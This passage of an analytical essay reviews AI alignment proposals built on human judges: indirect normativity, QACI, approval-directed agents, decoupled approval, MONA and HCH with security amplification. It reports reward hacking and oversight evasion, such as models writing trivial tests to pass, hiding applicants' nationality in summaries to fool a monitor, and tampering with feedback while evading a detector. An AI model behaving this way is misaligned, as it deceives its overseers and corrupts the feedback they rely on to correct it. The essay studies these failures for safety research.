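The judge can protect themselves by not making the prediction. The reply in the discussion was roughly that a judge who simulates the outside AI takes the same kind of risk as one who runs any other dangerous AI, so the same precautions apply. The original critic thought this was a good point. But the protection then depends on the judge following advice, rather than on the formula itself. The reply also covers only deliberate simulation, and a person who thinks carefully about how an AI would react is already making a rough prediction. Nobody in the discussion said how rough a prediction has to be before it is harmless.

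Another comment described the same mechanism more favorably. The AI cares only about a number in the judge's world, but it can act in our world, which the judge cares about and can't affect. The two might therefore trade, with the AI making our world good in return for a high score. On this view, the proposal is supposed to work through a bargain, and the mediocre world above results from bargaining badly.

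*An argument against indirect normativity*, a later LessWrong post, reports that Christiano agreed that an objection based on "basilisks" was serious. A basilisk is an imagined AI whose threats can affect anyone who reasons about it in enough detail. LessWrong did not allow discussion of the subject at the time, so the post leaves readers to construct the argument themselves, which makes the replies hard to follow. One commenter replied that blackmail threatens any AI with a certain kind of decision theory, whether or not a simulated judge defines its goal. Another argued that the simulated researchers could see any danger we can see now, and could refuse to bargain with anyone until they understood bargaining properly. That is reasonable advice for a group of careful researchers with plenty of time, but the definition starts with one person at a terminal.

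### What the judge does alone

Sealing the judge off from the machine deals with adversarial inputs by putting the judge in a situation about as far out of distribution as it could be. No human has ever existed as a program, alone, with an infinitely fast computer and no deadline.

One commenter compared being the judge to being kidnapped, locked in a box and told to spend the rest of your life on a moral question, such as whether to cure someone named Brad of cancer. After ten years you might be ill or bitter enough to give the wrong answer out of spite. If the judge expects the simulation to end once they answer, they also have a motive never to finish. Christiano replied that the judge has unlimited computing power, and that one of the first things they would do is make themselves an extremely pleasant place to work. They could also create company, from copies of themselves or other people,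 or by reconstructing people from simulations of worlds like Earth.

Each of these remedies is itself a new input. Another commenter pointed out that the first person has to build a community from nothing and organise it so that its members work well and their values don't drift, all without letting his or her own values change. The commenter thought this was far too hard for one person. Simulating worlds like Earth to find company also raises a moral problem, because many of those worlds would contain terrible suffering. A decent judge might refuse to create them, and so end up more isolated than a less scrupulous one.

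The judge's first decisions about the environment shape the person who makes the next ones. One commenter suggested that designing a whole world for oneself might change somebody as much as taking an untested drug. The commenter also imagined a more ordinary failure, which begins when the judge decides that an attractive companion would make the work easier. Because the machine can supply any pleasure on request, the judge could put the work off forever.

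The programs that the judge runs in earnest may be more dangerous. Suppose the judge sensibly asks T for the most convincing argument about what matters in life. T can examine every text up to a million words long and return the one that this particular judge would find most convincing. That is a search of all of X (the last row of the table in the first section) with the judge as its target, and the outside AI plays no part in it. A more cautious judge would instead ask for something like a list of the objections philosophers have made to each view. But the judge must already have had that caution when the builders made the recordings.

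Like Dai's emulated people, the judge might work out that they were being simulated. An infinitely powerful computer is strong evidence that one is in a hypothetical situation, and Christiano admitted that this discovery would change his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people, though he didn't say in which direction. A judge might conclude that nothing in the room matters and become careless about what they create there. Or they might conclude that hypothetical people matter as much as anyone, and selfishly tell the AI to serve them instead of us. Even though the judge would be right about being simulated, that belief could make their verdict useless to the people who asked for it.

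*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that the builders can't avoid shaping the verdict when they set up the simulation. For example, they must decide whether to simulate hunger. Hunger makes people think less clearly and be less generous, but knowing what it is like may be part of what makes them care about others who suffer. The choice is partly ethical, although it looks technical. The essay makes the same complaint about choosing how long the simulation should run. People have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, but they have no intuitions about whether a simulated brain should get two centuries or nine.

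Christiano intended to let the judge reflect until their views stopped changing, which would at least remove the need to specify a length of time. Anyone could check whether the views were stable without knowing what is good. But stability is weak evidence that the views are good, because a judge's views could also stop changing after the judge found a bad argument irresistible.

### Replacing a question in a recorded day

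About ten years later, Tamsin Leake proposed a version called the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI, pronounced "quashy"), which keeps the judge sealed off from the machine but in a far more ordinary setting. Orthogonal, the research group that developed QACI, describes it in *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* as a way to carry out a "long reflection", an extended period of thought about values before anyone acts on them.

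In QACI, a real person receives a computer file containing a question, which can be arbitrary, and has a fixed interval, perhaps a day, to write another file in answer. This happens once, in the actual world. The AI's goal then refers to what the person would have written that day if the question file had contained something else. Christiano's definition needs a model of a brain, whereas QACI uses the person and the whole world around them, including their colleagues.

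To make this precise, someone has to say in mathematics what it means to swap one file for another in a complete description of a world. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a function it calls a carver, which splits a world into the question file and everything else. It also supplies a procedure for finding the corresponding file in other possible worlds, and a procedure for putting a different file in its place. Write w for the world, q for the original question and r for the rest. Then the steps are

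w → (q, r) → (q′, r) → w′ → answer′

where q′ is the new question and w′ is the world that results when the day runs forward with q′ on the desk. A similar carving picks the answer out of w′.

Orthogonal calls the difficulty of finding the right files the blob location problem. It is the counterpart of the search for H and can go wrong in similar ways. The rough sketch concedes that the procedure would return garbage the vast majority of the time if applied to arbitrary worlds. The hope is that the successes agree with one another and so outweigh the failures, which would be scattered. This is plausible if the failures are random, but the proposal has no evidence yet that they would be. Leake and Persson later set out the full mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, which they thought filled in most of the critical details.

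The builders write the first replacement question, which might explain the situation and ask what the AI's goal should be. A day isn't long enough to answer that, so the person can write notes and specify the next question, which goes to a fresh copy of the same person on the same morning. That copy reads the notes, works for a day and passes on more notes and another question, so the AI never chooses what is asked. A thousand years of thought would consist of about 365,000 single days, each lived by a different copy. Nobody goes mad from isolation, and each copy starts out with the values the person had that morning.

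Only the notes accumulate. One critic objected that strange ideas could take over the chain, since an idea that gets its reader to pass it on will survive whether or not it is true. Leake admitted having no answer, but thought this unlikely enough that the plan still had promise. Starting fresh each morning may make the problem worse in one respect, because the reader never has a chance to grow tired of a seductive idea.

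The ordinary setting also brings back other people, who are absent from Christiano's bare room. The critic imagined that, after many repetitions of the day, small differences would lead somebody elsewhere in the simulated world to switch on a hostile AI. The AI would realise that it was in a simulation, break into the person's computer, and write the answer itself. Leake accepted that this was possible and had to hope that it never happened. The risk grows with the length of the chain. If the chance were one in a million each day, and the days were independent, a chain of 365,000 days would have about a 31% chance of including such an event. Leake suggested having a thousand copies of the person check one another's work, but conceded that a hostile AI could break into their computers as well.

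### Relying on the person instead

Neither version lists inputs to exclude. Everything the judge encounters after the recording ends counts, so the judge has to reject whatever would mislead them. Applying the definition requires no knowledge of what is good, so it isn't circular in the way that "ignore the wrong verdicts" was. But the argument that the result will be good relies on the judge's character and good sense, the same judgement that the definition was meant to capture. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano raised the possibility of having the judge rate actions instead of whole worlds, but did not settle whether that would work as well.

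Builders would therefore have to trust that the search for H, or the carving of the files, finds the right person, and that this person can manage their own inputs for as long as it takes. An early commenter asked how anyone could tell that a "reasonably intelligent" human is above the minimum, since a village fool would presumably fail. Christiano replied that the AI has to be clever enough to understand what the definition is for. He added that this assumes the process works for the reasons we think it does.

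If nearly everyone who reflected for long enough arrived at the same values, the choice of person would hardly matter. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* finds this too uncertain to bet the future on. QACI at least allows some testing. Builders could give each of a hundred volunteers a strange file in the morning, supposedly from an earlier copy of the volunteer, read the replies at the end of the day, and reject the volunteers who follow bad instructions. They couldn't test volunteers on the file that would arrive on day 300,000, because nobody will have written it.

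## Approval-directed agents: a judge who rates the machine's own proposals

In 2014 Christiano moved the judge back into ordinary life. His 2012 judge had to score whole worlds from inside a sealed simulation. The new judge, whom he calls Hugh, only has to say how good a single action would be. A machine called Arthur chooses what to do by a rule set out in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*: estimate the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then take the action with the highest estimate. In symbols,

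choose a to maximise V(a)

where V(a) is the extent to which the judge would consider a to be a good action, upon reflection. This is the approval function V(x) from the first section with most of the input held fixed. The builder settles who the judge is and how the judge reflects, and the machine supplies a.

### Why an action should be easier to judge than a future

A judge of actions needs to know only what the machine knows, as in the example of the diamond in one of two boxes. Christiano adds on Arbital that people could therefore do the reflection in real life, with help from AI systems, instead of leaving it hypothetical.

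The judge must rate the machine's choice by the risks known when it was made, though, and ignore how it turned out. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and expects Hugh to know for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action was best and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh could prevent this by giving turning back 0.995 instead of 0 when the bridge would have held. A careless rating rule can therefore lead to a dangerous choice even when nobody has manipulated anyone.

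Hugh's judgment also limits how well Arthur can perform. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so at chess it plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when it could find better ones. Christiano expected Hugh's judgment to improve with more time and more help. He also thought the design would fail gracefully, in that Arthur would just do lazy work if Hugh were apathetic and rated everything superficially. That seems right if superficial ratings are merely noisy, but Arthur will produce neat headings if Hugh reliably approves anything that has them.

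### The machine chooses the input again

Nothing the outside AI wrote could reach the 2012 judge during the preparation period. In the approval-directed design, the machine writes the action *a* that the judge rates, and *a* can be a long document, such as a bridge design or a letter to the bank. Christiano admits that a machine may optimise its actions so that "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment", and this risk applies directly here.

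He adds that this incentive operates only when a human sees the proposed action, not when the machine carries it out. A machine rewarded for Hugh's happiness next month might start changing Hugh now, whereas one that maximises V(a) gains only from what is in the proposal. The proposal alone may still be enough to influence Hugh.

### Ratings that nobody collects

Since V(a) is a fact about what Hugh would say, Arthur can predict Hugh's ratings of billions of small decisions without consulting him. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns this into a training procedure. A learning program, A, proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system carries it out. Otherwise another program, B, reviews the proposal and may challenge it. If B does, a human operator examines the case with the help of further programs of the same kind. The operator scores A's proposal and B's challenge, each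 as +1 or −1, and A then has to propose something else.

Rare review protects the operator by leaving fewer chances to wear them down or threaten them, but it does not change what A learns to propose, because training rewards A for the score an action gets when someone reviews it. If a flattering paragraph raises that score, A will learn to include it every time, and the system will carry out nearly all of those actions unread. B may not help either, because it gets 0 for staying silent and −1 for a challenge the operator rejects. If the paragraph would persuade the operator to reject a challenge, B learns to stay silent.

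Christiano calls the missing property soundness, which requires that the operator and assistants be able to stop A from finding actions that are useless but immune to criticism. They can learn which tricks work and correct for them, but only where a few failures are tolerable. He distinguishes deceptions that B could rebut from attacks that stop the operator from consulting B, such as a threat or a hacked computer. An earlier version put a slightly less intelligent filtering program between the learners and the operator. He withdrew it because A and B might implicitly communicate with the filter, in which case its limited intelligence would guarantee nothing. He wrote that this might be a bad omen.

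### A few hours at a desk

Arbital suggests asking what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk "under completely normal conditions". The judge's values and beliefs have less room to drift in a few hours of thought than in centuries. These conditions also have the real content that Wright's test required, since a stranger could check whether Hugh was at his desk, how long he had been there and whether he had eaten.

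The conditions cover the judge's surroundings, but the machine chooses the proposal the judge reads. Suppose the proposal is a three-page letter. People don't normally receive letters that a machine has selected, out of every possible letter, for their effect on the reader. If "completely normal conditions" excludes such letters, someone has to say which letters are normal, and if it doesn't, the machine may send whichever letter gets the judge's approval.

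The question asks what Hugh would say if he "understood the current situation", but understanding a complicated plan could take more than an afternoon, and Hugh may depend on the machine to explain the situation to him. When builders train on real ratings, people have to actually do this reflection. Christiano had in mind something like a week of work between people and existing AI systems, and he called it a big open question whether that would leave a person well enough informed.

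### Approving of the thinking as well

Christiano's most interesting answer is that Arthur should also choose the steps of its own thinking by asking whether Hugh would approve of them. Suppose Hugh overrates any plan that reminds him of his late father. An agent that optimizes only for the final rating has a reason to look for such weak spots. Hugh would not approve of that search, so Arthur would not carry it out.

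In Arbital's notation, each internal decision i has its own approval function Vᵢ, which ranks the possible ways of taking that step. The alternative is to choose internal steps for their effect on V(a). Christiano preferred separate functions where they were feasible, though he saw no decisive problem with the alternative. The choice matters a great deal for manipulation, because an agent that chooses its thoughts to raise V(a) will think about Hugh's father.

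This is a rather clever exclusion condition because Hugh can forbid the search for his weak spots without knowing what they are. But he has to recognise the search when he sees it. For example, "Write ten drafts and keep the clearest" sounds harmless, but it is a search for persuasive wording if Arthur measures clarity by how readily Hugh would agree.

Working out whether Hugh would approve of a step takes further steps, which also creates a regress. Christiano accepts that this regress has to end. A program moves a number from one register to another because that is the next instruction, and it could not check whether Hugh would approve without moving more numbers. The regress ends with instructions that a programmer wrote and simple rules of thumb that someone chose, or that a machine learned, because they tend to lead to approved behaviour.

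A lot depends on where the bottom layer came from. If people wrote it, the chain ends in their judgement about ordinary code. In a modern neural network, training adjusts the bottom layer by trial and error according to how the final output scores. Christiano noted in 2016 that such methods in some sense optimise outward behaviour directly. Training would keep habits that happen to exploit Hugh's errors, because they score well, even if Arthur never set out to find an error. On Arbital, Christiano asks whether feedback could shape the internal processes instead, and says it isn't clear how anyone would analyse a system made of approval-directed parts.

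### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) formalized part of Christiano's idea mathematically in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They studied tampering, in which a machine's actions alter the feedback it learns from. For example, a machine might find a button that adds a point to whatever score it is about to receive.

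In their model, the machine is in a state s, takes an action a, and asks the judge about an action k, called the query. The judge's approval of k is d = δ(s, k). Meanwhile the machine's action has moved the world to a new state s′, and what the machine receives is c(s′, k, d), where c is a corruption function. If c can be anything at all, learning is impossible, because c might replace every answer with the same number. The researchers therefore assume

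c(s′, k, d) = d + c(s′)

where c(s′) is a fixed amount for each state. The distortion can depend on what the machine did, through s′, but not on what it asked.

Ordinary training asks about the action the machine has just taken, so k = a. Decoupled approval draws a and k independently from the machine's current policy, its set of probabilities for choosing each action. The machine takes a, asks about k, and adjusts only the probability of k. Suppose the button adds 1 to the score and the machine currently presses it half the time:

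| Action | Judge's approval | Score if the machine asks about what it did | Average score if it asks separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the room | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Press the button | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

With separate questions, the bonus from the button goes to both actions equally and no longer favours pressing it. The general proof is short. Write π(k | s) for the probability of choosing k in state s, and ∇ log π(k | s) for the direction that raises it. The average adjustment is

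E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last term splits into two factors because a and k are independent. The second factor is zero because the probabilities must add up to 1, so any increase in one is offset by decreases in others. This leaves the adjustment the machine would have made without tampering.

The team tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where a machine collected apples. The world stored the machine's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the machine could pick up. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to tampering in 78% of episodes. With one of the two learning methods tested, training on approval for one step at a time cut this to 18%, and decoupling cut it to 6%, the same rate as for a machine with secure feedback.

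They also used a learned detector to penalise tampering. The detector caught all the tampering by a machine trained without it, but a machine trained against it learned to shift each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A rule that excludes every known trick can therefore fail once a search is rewarded for getting round it.

### Can the question corrupt the answer?

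Uesato and colleagues' model relies on an assumption that rules out what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves. They say this assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that decoupling would still help if such actions were rare enough, but leave the proof to others. They also assume that the approval is accurate. In the apple experiment, the approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, not from a person.

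Now suppose proposal k is worded so attractively that anyone who reads it rates it too highly. A builder could treat the inflated part of the rating as corruption, but this corruption depends on k, so choosing a independently doesn't remove it. Or the builder could treat the whole rating as δ(s, k), since it is the judge's sincere opinion. The model then contains no corruption, and the theorem implies that the machine will learn to prefer k. Decoupling protects the rating on its way from the judge to the machine, but it can't show whether the judge was right.

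### Rewarding one step at a time

The path can also be corrupted over several steps, as when a machine prepares something today that will win it a high rating tomorrow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a project at Google DeepMind, tried to remove the reward for such preparation. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each step to increase the total of that step's reward and all later ones. MONA adjusts each step to increase only

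rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The machine can still learn to do things that pay off in the long run, provided the overseer can see the point of them.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness, and the program was rewarded for passing them. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests and then bad programs that passed them. Training with MONA on the same rewards led to a lower training score but better programs, as measured by tests the model never saw.

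Another experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised each application, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. When finances were identical, it wrote warmly about a Welsh applicant and doubtfully about an English one, and the monitor almost never objected. Under MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

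The method is attractive because the overseer did not have to detect the trick in either case. But the source of the approval matters. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the result as the approval, the summaries began to encode nationality again, because they could influence the frozen copy. The team concludes that approval must depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. If the overseer watches the final outcome and rewards each step accordingly, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again. Asking better forecasters is also risky, because traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, leading the overseer to approve a trick that nobody had explained. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) takes up the open problem of how to choose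 the approval.

This conflicts with the remedies discussed earlier, giving people a longer look and taking account of their later regret, which let them correct a verdict once they know more. Researchers have proposed treating sycophancy that way, by showing raters a simulation of the advice's consequences. Farquhar's team thinks this risks encouraging the longer schemes that MONA is meant to prevent. They would rather have people judge in advance and address sycophancy by other means.

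Those other means are necessary. The team proves that a machine trained with MONA has no incentive, at any given step, to control later states or rewards. But it still has an incentive to control rᴬ for the current step, for instance by making a human rater believe the action will turn out well. A flattering reply takes only one step, so MONA doesn't remove the incentive to give one. The researchers recommend steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, so the method depends on the overseer's accuracy. They also accept that MONA would probably never have found the famous move in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top Go players. They don't recommend the method for current systems.

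### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks all of these fixes are for a design that nobody should want. Turner and Garrett Baker argued this in 2022 on the website TurnTrout, and Turner restated the argument in a sequel there, explicitly criticizing approval-directed agents among other approaches.

In one thought experiment, a mother has a son who has been misbehaving at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. At first, the two versions of the son behave alike. Then the second notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans more highly if they involve the gym. As he gets cleverer, he finds stranger flaws in her evaluations, until a plan to scribble certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees scores ten million points under his model of her. He carries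 it out because he never cared about hard work itself.

The argument doesn't require the boy to tamper with his mother. The grader could be a mathematical function, or a question about how Einstein, who is dead and can't be tampered with, would rate the plan. Any such grader makes errors, and a search for the highest rating tends to find them. Turner and Baker add that the problem is just as bad when the task is planting flowers, which suggests to them that the fault lies in the design and not in the complexity of human values. The design has two parts that work against each other, one searching for plans that fool the grader and the other guarding against them.

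This directly challenges Christiano's remark that if Arthur turned out cleverer than Hugh expected, the only problem would be some wasted intelligence. Arthur could use the extra intelligence to make bad proposals look good. Turner estimates about a 95% chance that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent. These are personal estimates, not based on measurements.

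When someone pointed out that a grader could safely give 1 to a single exact plan for chewing bubble gum and 0 to everything else, Turner limited the claim to plans that people could not have specified themselves. Turner also concedes that the problem should be "pretty tame" when there are only a few possible actions, but thinks it returns once an action can be three paragraphs of English.

### What the critics answered

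The first essay gives the example of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years evaluating a plan and still fall for it. In the comments on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Dai replied that a sensible judge would spend 4,999 of those years improving themselves and their AI helpers. If they still weren't sure they could evaluate the plan safely, they would return an error without looking at it. Turner answered that the procedure would still have to be perfectly robust. Dai's policy has some merit, because an unread plan can't influence the judge's decision not to read it. But a judge who does read a plan relies on a belief about their own readiness that they formed before seeing anything like it.

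Rohin Shah, later the senior author on the MONA project, asked what the alternative was. A mother who tries to instil a love of hard work in her son has to use her own judgement, and she might get it slightly wrong. Her son could come to love difficulty instead, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Similarly, trainers who mistake a picture of diamonds for real diamonds and reward an AI for it may produce an AI that wants pictures. Shah also thought a grader needn't be flawless, only good enough that the agent it is grading can't fool it. The grader could also examine the agent's reasoning as well as the finished plan.

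Turner replied that values can be imperfect without being disastrous, since an agent that wants diamonds doesn't want to be fooled about them. It may make mistakes, but it won't look for them. Shah objected that an AI trying to make diamonds more cheaply has to decide how much impurity a diamond can contain, and every saving pushes it towards the edge of its own concept of a diamond. Dai added that people often arrive at terrible ideologies by sincerely trying to answer hard questions, without anyone trying to trick them. Turner accepted that this made dangerous thoughts seem more common, but not that it made the design workable. Turner's later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

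Turner seems right that an agent aiming at the verdict itself will put the judge under the greatest strain, and Shah is right that the judge's errors can enter during training instead. The judge may do better during training, because it faces a limited number of inputs from a machine that isn't yet looking for faults. This is only a difference of degree, since the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned during training to pick out the 2% of users they could exploit. Nobody can later check what an AI learned about clearing a forest for houses in the way a jeweller can check whether it learned to want real diamonds.

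Christiano and Turner also disagree less than the argument suggests. Turner's description fits an agent that maximises V(a) using whatever reasoning works. An agent that takes only approved steps of thought would not habitually look for errors in the judge. Each step might also offer only a few options, which is the case Turner considers tame. But a series of such choices can still produce a very large number of outcomes, as when a program writes a letter by picking each word from a short list.

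## Breaking inputs into pieces too simple to mislead

Even if a three-page letter can mislead Hugh, perhaps no single word of it can. In 2016 Christiano proposed dividing the machine's message among many copies of Hugh, so that no copy sees enough of it to be misled. He called the goal security amplification, which means combining fallible judges into a group harder to fool than any of its members.

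### Humans consulting HCH

The group comes from a definition called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* presents HCH as Christiano's best precise model of "a human's enlightened judgment", though a pretty problematic one.

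HCH can serve as the judge in an approval-directed agent, so that V(a) is the rating HCH would give action a. But nobody can collect such ratings as training data, so the versions engineers could build replace the copies with a program's predictions of their answers.

Ought, a research organisation that studied the idea, illustrates the scale on its *Factored Cognition* project page. In its example, a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 very fast copies of themselves to help, each of whom also experiences only 15 minutes. If each copy has 100 assistants, and each of those assistants has 100 more, the third level alone contains a million people, who together do 250,000 hours of thinking while the first person waits.

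The definition of HCH refers to itself, so more than one machine may satisfy it, as a commenter on the 2018 version, *Humans Consulting HCH*, pointed out. For example, if Hugh always repeats what the machine tells him, a machine that answers "seven" to everything fits the definition. A budget prevents this by making each Hugh share a limited number of questions among the copies he consults, so that the chain ends with copies who must answer without help.

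Extra copies of a person help with random lapses. Christiano imagines that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, and a large group could outvote the rare member in that mood. But if a clever argument turns one copy into a saboteur, showing it to ten copies produces ten saboteurs, just as Boghossian's 17,000 people all mistake the same cow for a horse. Christiano calls such an input an attack, which he defines as a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating. Cooperating includes being honest and following instructions.

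### Reading a letter without seeing it

Christiano's method for dividing up the input is called meta-execution. The copies work with messages, which are short texts that can contain pointers. A pointer is a label that stands for another message or for another copy. Hugh might see only this:

Should I approve [red], given what [blue] says in its favour?

The plan is behind [red] and a long, warm letter is behind [blue]. Hugh can open a pointer, but he may find only a line of text with more pointers in it. He can also start a new copy of himself and send it a question, or give his answer, which ends his part. Opening or sending a message uses one unit of a budget, and anyone who sends a question must include part of their budget with it.

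Suppose Hugh asks a copy what reasons [blue] gives. The copy finds that [blue] is a list of sentences and asks other copies what each one asserts, and they in turn ask about the words. Without reading the flattery himself, Hugh eventually learns that sentence 14 praises the reader, which he can ignore.

The system also saves each copy as it was before receiving a question, so it can put each new question to a fresh copy and a persistent attacker can't wear anyone down.

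What a copy sees depends partly on the original input and partly on the other copies, who try not to send one another anything misleading. An attacker controls only the original input. Christiano hopes that getting something harmful past all those cautious copies is much harder than showing it to one person.

### Three vulnerabilities

To see whether this was plausible, Christiano worked through some imaginary weaknesses. In the simplest, the judge breaks down on seeing, or even thinking of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about the weakness, so nobody can ban the phrase.

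In meta-execution, a copy might receive "the assertion that [x] has the property [y]". Another copy learns that [y] means lacking the property [z], and another that [z] means performing the activity [w]. Collectively the copies have understood the sentence, but none of them has seen the three words together. The copies can also vary their wording at random, so the attacker can't easily predict it. Christiano accepts that the method probably couldn't help if the fatal phrase were as common as "one more".

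Parsing a thousand-word message this way all at once would take a lot of work, so Christiano planned to do it in rounds. A first group might learn to handle sentences by splitting them into words. Engineers would train a fast model to imitate that group, and a second group made of copies of the model could then split whole messages into sentences.

Splitting sentences into words doesn't protect the judge from a bad argument that seems irresistible, because somebody eventually has to evaluate the argument. Christiano suggests evaluating its structure, so a copy sees "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and looks for a way to check this without opening all three pointers. He also suggests testing whether an argument persuaded someone unreasonably by asking whether they would still think they should have been convinced if they fully understood how it happened. This test isn't circular, because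 it doesn't mention the right answer. It resembles Lewis's definition of valuing as desiring to desire, in that the judge evaluates their own first reaction.

Some judgements can't be broken into smaller ones. A person may answer a question by intuition in twenty seconds and have nothing to add. Christiano's example is a thought experiment about torture and simulations that makes the judge panic and answer irrationally. An attacker could make a whole decision depend on that answer. The other copies of the judge can respond by asking the question in many random variations, looking for reasons to distrust intuition on the subject, and treating the answer as only one piece of evidence. This should work when the wording causes the problem, but if the judge panics at every version, averaging the answers won't remove the error.

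### Measuring simplicity in bits

The proposal needs a way to say which pieces are simple. Christiano imagines picking a query, meaning anything one can ask over a text channel, at random. He might type random characters, ask about an event in his life, or toss coins to choose among ever narrower groups of questions. Half the time, he picks a query and then picks one of the subqueries that arise in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this procedure produces the query Q, the complexity of Q is

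k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q)

measured in bits. A query that turns up once in about a thousand draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and each extra bit halves its probability. The distribution µ is a base distribution, a trusted source of ordinary inputs, and k(Q) is the selection pressure needed to find Q by sampling from it. The same way of counting also underlies proposals to limit how hard a machine searches.

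Christiano hopes that every query above some threshold of complexity, k₀, can be split into simpler ones, and that every query below it is safe for one person. If so, the group can break any query above k₀ into pieces, and break up those pieces in turn, until each is too simple to contain an attack. The simplest attack on the group would then have to be more complex than the simplest attack on a single member. Groups made of such groups would be even harder to attack.

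But a piece isn't automatically simpler than the query it came from. Suppose every query has N subqueries, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the queries that lead to the subquery Q′. Half the time the procedure picks a query and then one of its N subqueries, so

µ(Q′) ≥ (1/2N) · [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …]

Q′ is simpler than Q₁ if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q₁). The formula guarantees this when Q₁ makes up less than 1/(2N) of the total in brackets, which means that someone who saw only the subquery would have less than a 1 in 2N chance of guessing the original query. With 16 subqueries, that is 1 in 32, so each subquery has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original.

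The question "When did [a] happen?" reveals little about the larger question it came from, which could be about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu, or thousands of other things. "Is the clause on page 7,412 acceptable?" may reveal more, since few contracts are that long.

Discarding 5 bits only breaks even, and discarding 6 guarantees a saving of one bit. At that rate, reducing a 100-bit query to 27 bits would take 73 rounds of splitting and produce about 10^88 pieces. Christiano expects the real savings to be larger, because simple questions also appear in µ in other ways, and trained models would stand in for most of the tree. He was also sure this wasn't the right definition of complexity and hoped for a better one.

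Christiano estimated the threshold by asking how many random queries a team could test for attacks. One person generating a query every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. He suspected that a little deliberate effort would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so a team could check the equivalent of 10^8 random queries, or about 27 bits of selection pressure. He felt fairly safe relying on 10^8 queries to contain no attack and fairly unsafe relying on 10^30, or about 100 bits. He didn't know where between the two attacks would begin to appear.

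William Saunders calculates in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that a judge limited to 10^8 possible inputs could see only about 10 words of typical English or 6 pixels of a greyscale image. With 10^30 possible inputs, the judge could see about 38 words or 24 pixels.

An input of ten words can sway Hugh, such as "Your late father would have wanted you to approve this."

### Who certifies the simple queries?

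The measure of complexity depends on a judgement about what is harmful, because Christiano builds µ from "not-actively-evil" strategies for choosing queries. If µ included the strategy "think of the cruellest thing you could say to Hugh", cruel messages would be fairly probable and would count as simple under the formula. Someone therefore has to decide which strategies are benign. This is easier than deciding which queries are benign, since there are far fewer strategies and their purposes are easier to see. But a mistake about a strategy also affects queries derived from the ones it produces, because half the queries in µ come from taking other queries apart.

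People also have to decide what counts as an attack. Christiano concedes that "behaves badly" is imprecise and suggests that it means something like failing to do even roughly what we want. That clearly covers a judge who begins sabotaging the group, but it may not cover one who rates a plan 0.8 instead of 0.6 because of a remark about his father. If the testers ignore such small effects, a maximiser can combine many of them.

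Finally, someone has to certify that the simple queries are safe. Random testing can miss some of them, since a query with a probability of one in 10^8 has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 10^8 draws. But probabilities add up to 1, so at most 10^8 queries can have a probability of one in 10^8 or higher. People could in principle list and read them all, at 30 seconds each, in about 400 working years, which a large company could afford.

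The proposal's strongest feature is that people can check a fixed list of simple queries before any search begins, taking as long as they like and consulting colleagues. A judge answering a screening question, by contrast, is already looking at something the machine chose. The people checking the list would still approve any query that misleads everyone who reads it.

Even if each piece has been certified, the way the copies combine them may still be unsafe. Suppose Hugh splits "What should the machine do?" into "What does the user want?" and "What would be best by that standard?" Both questions look harmless, but answering the second means searching for whatever scores highest on a rough description of the user's values, so the group has accidentally built a maximiser. Christiano concludes that the copies would have to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and that being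 sensible would not be enough.

### An argument that survives every inspection

Christiano describes one way an irresistible argument might defeat any amount of splitting. The argument convinces Hugh. He looks at an outline of how he evaluated it and thinks he was right to be convinced. He then finds an outline of that second evaluation convincing too, and so on without end. Christiano calls this a fixed point because another round of scrutiny doesn't change the verdict. If such an argument exists, security amplification can never make an attack harder than finding that argument.

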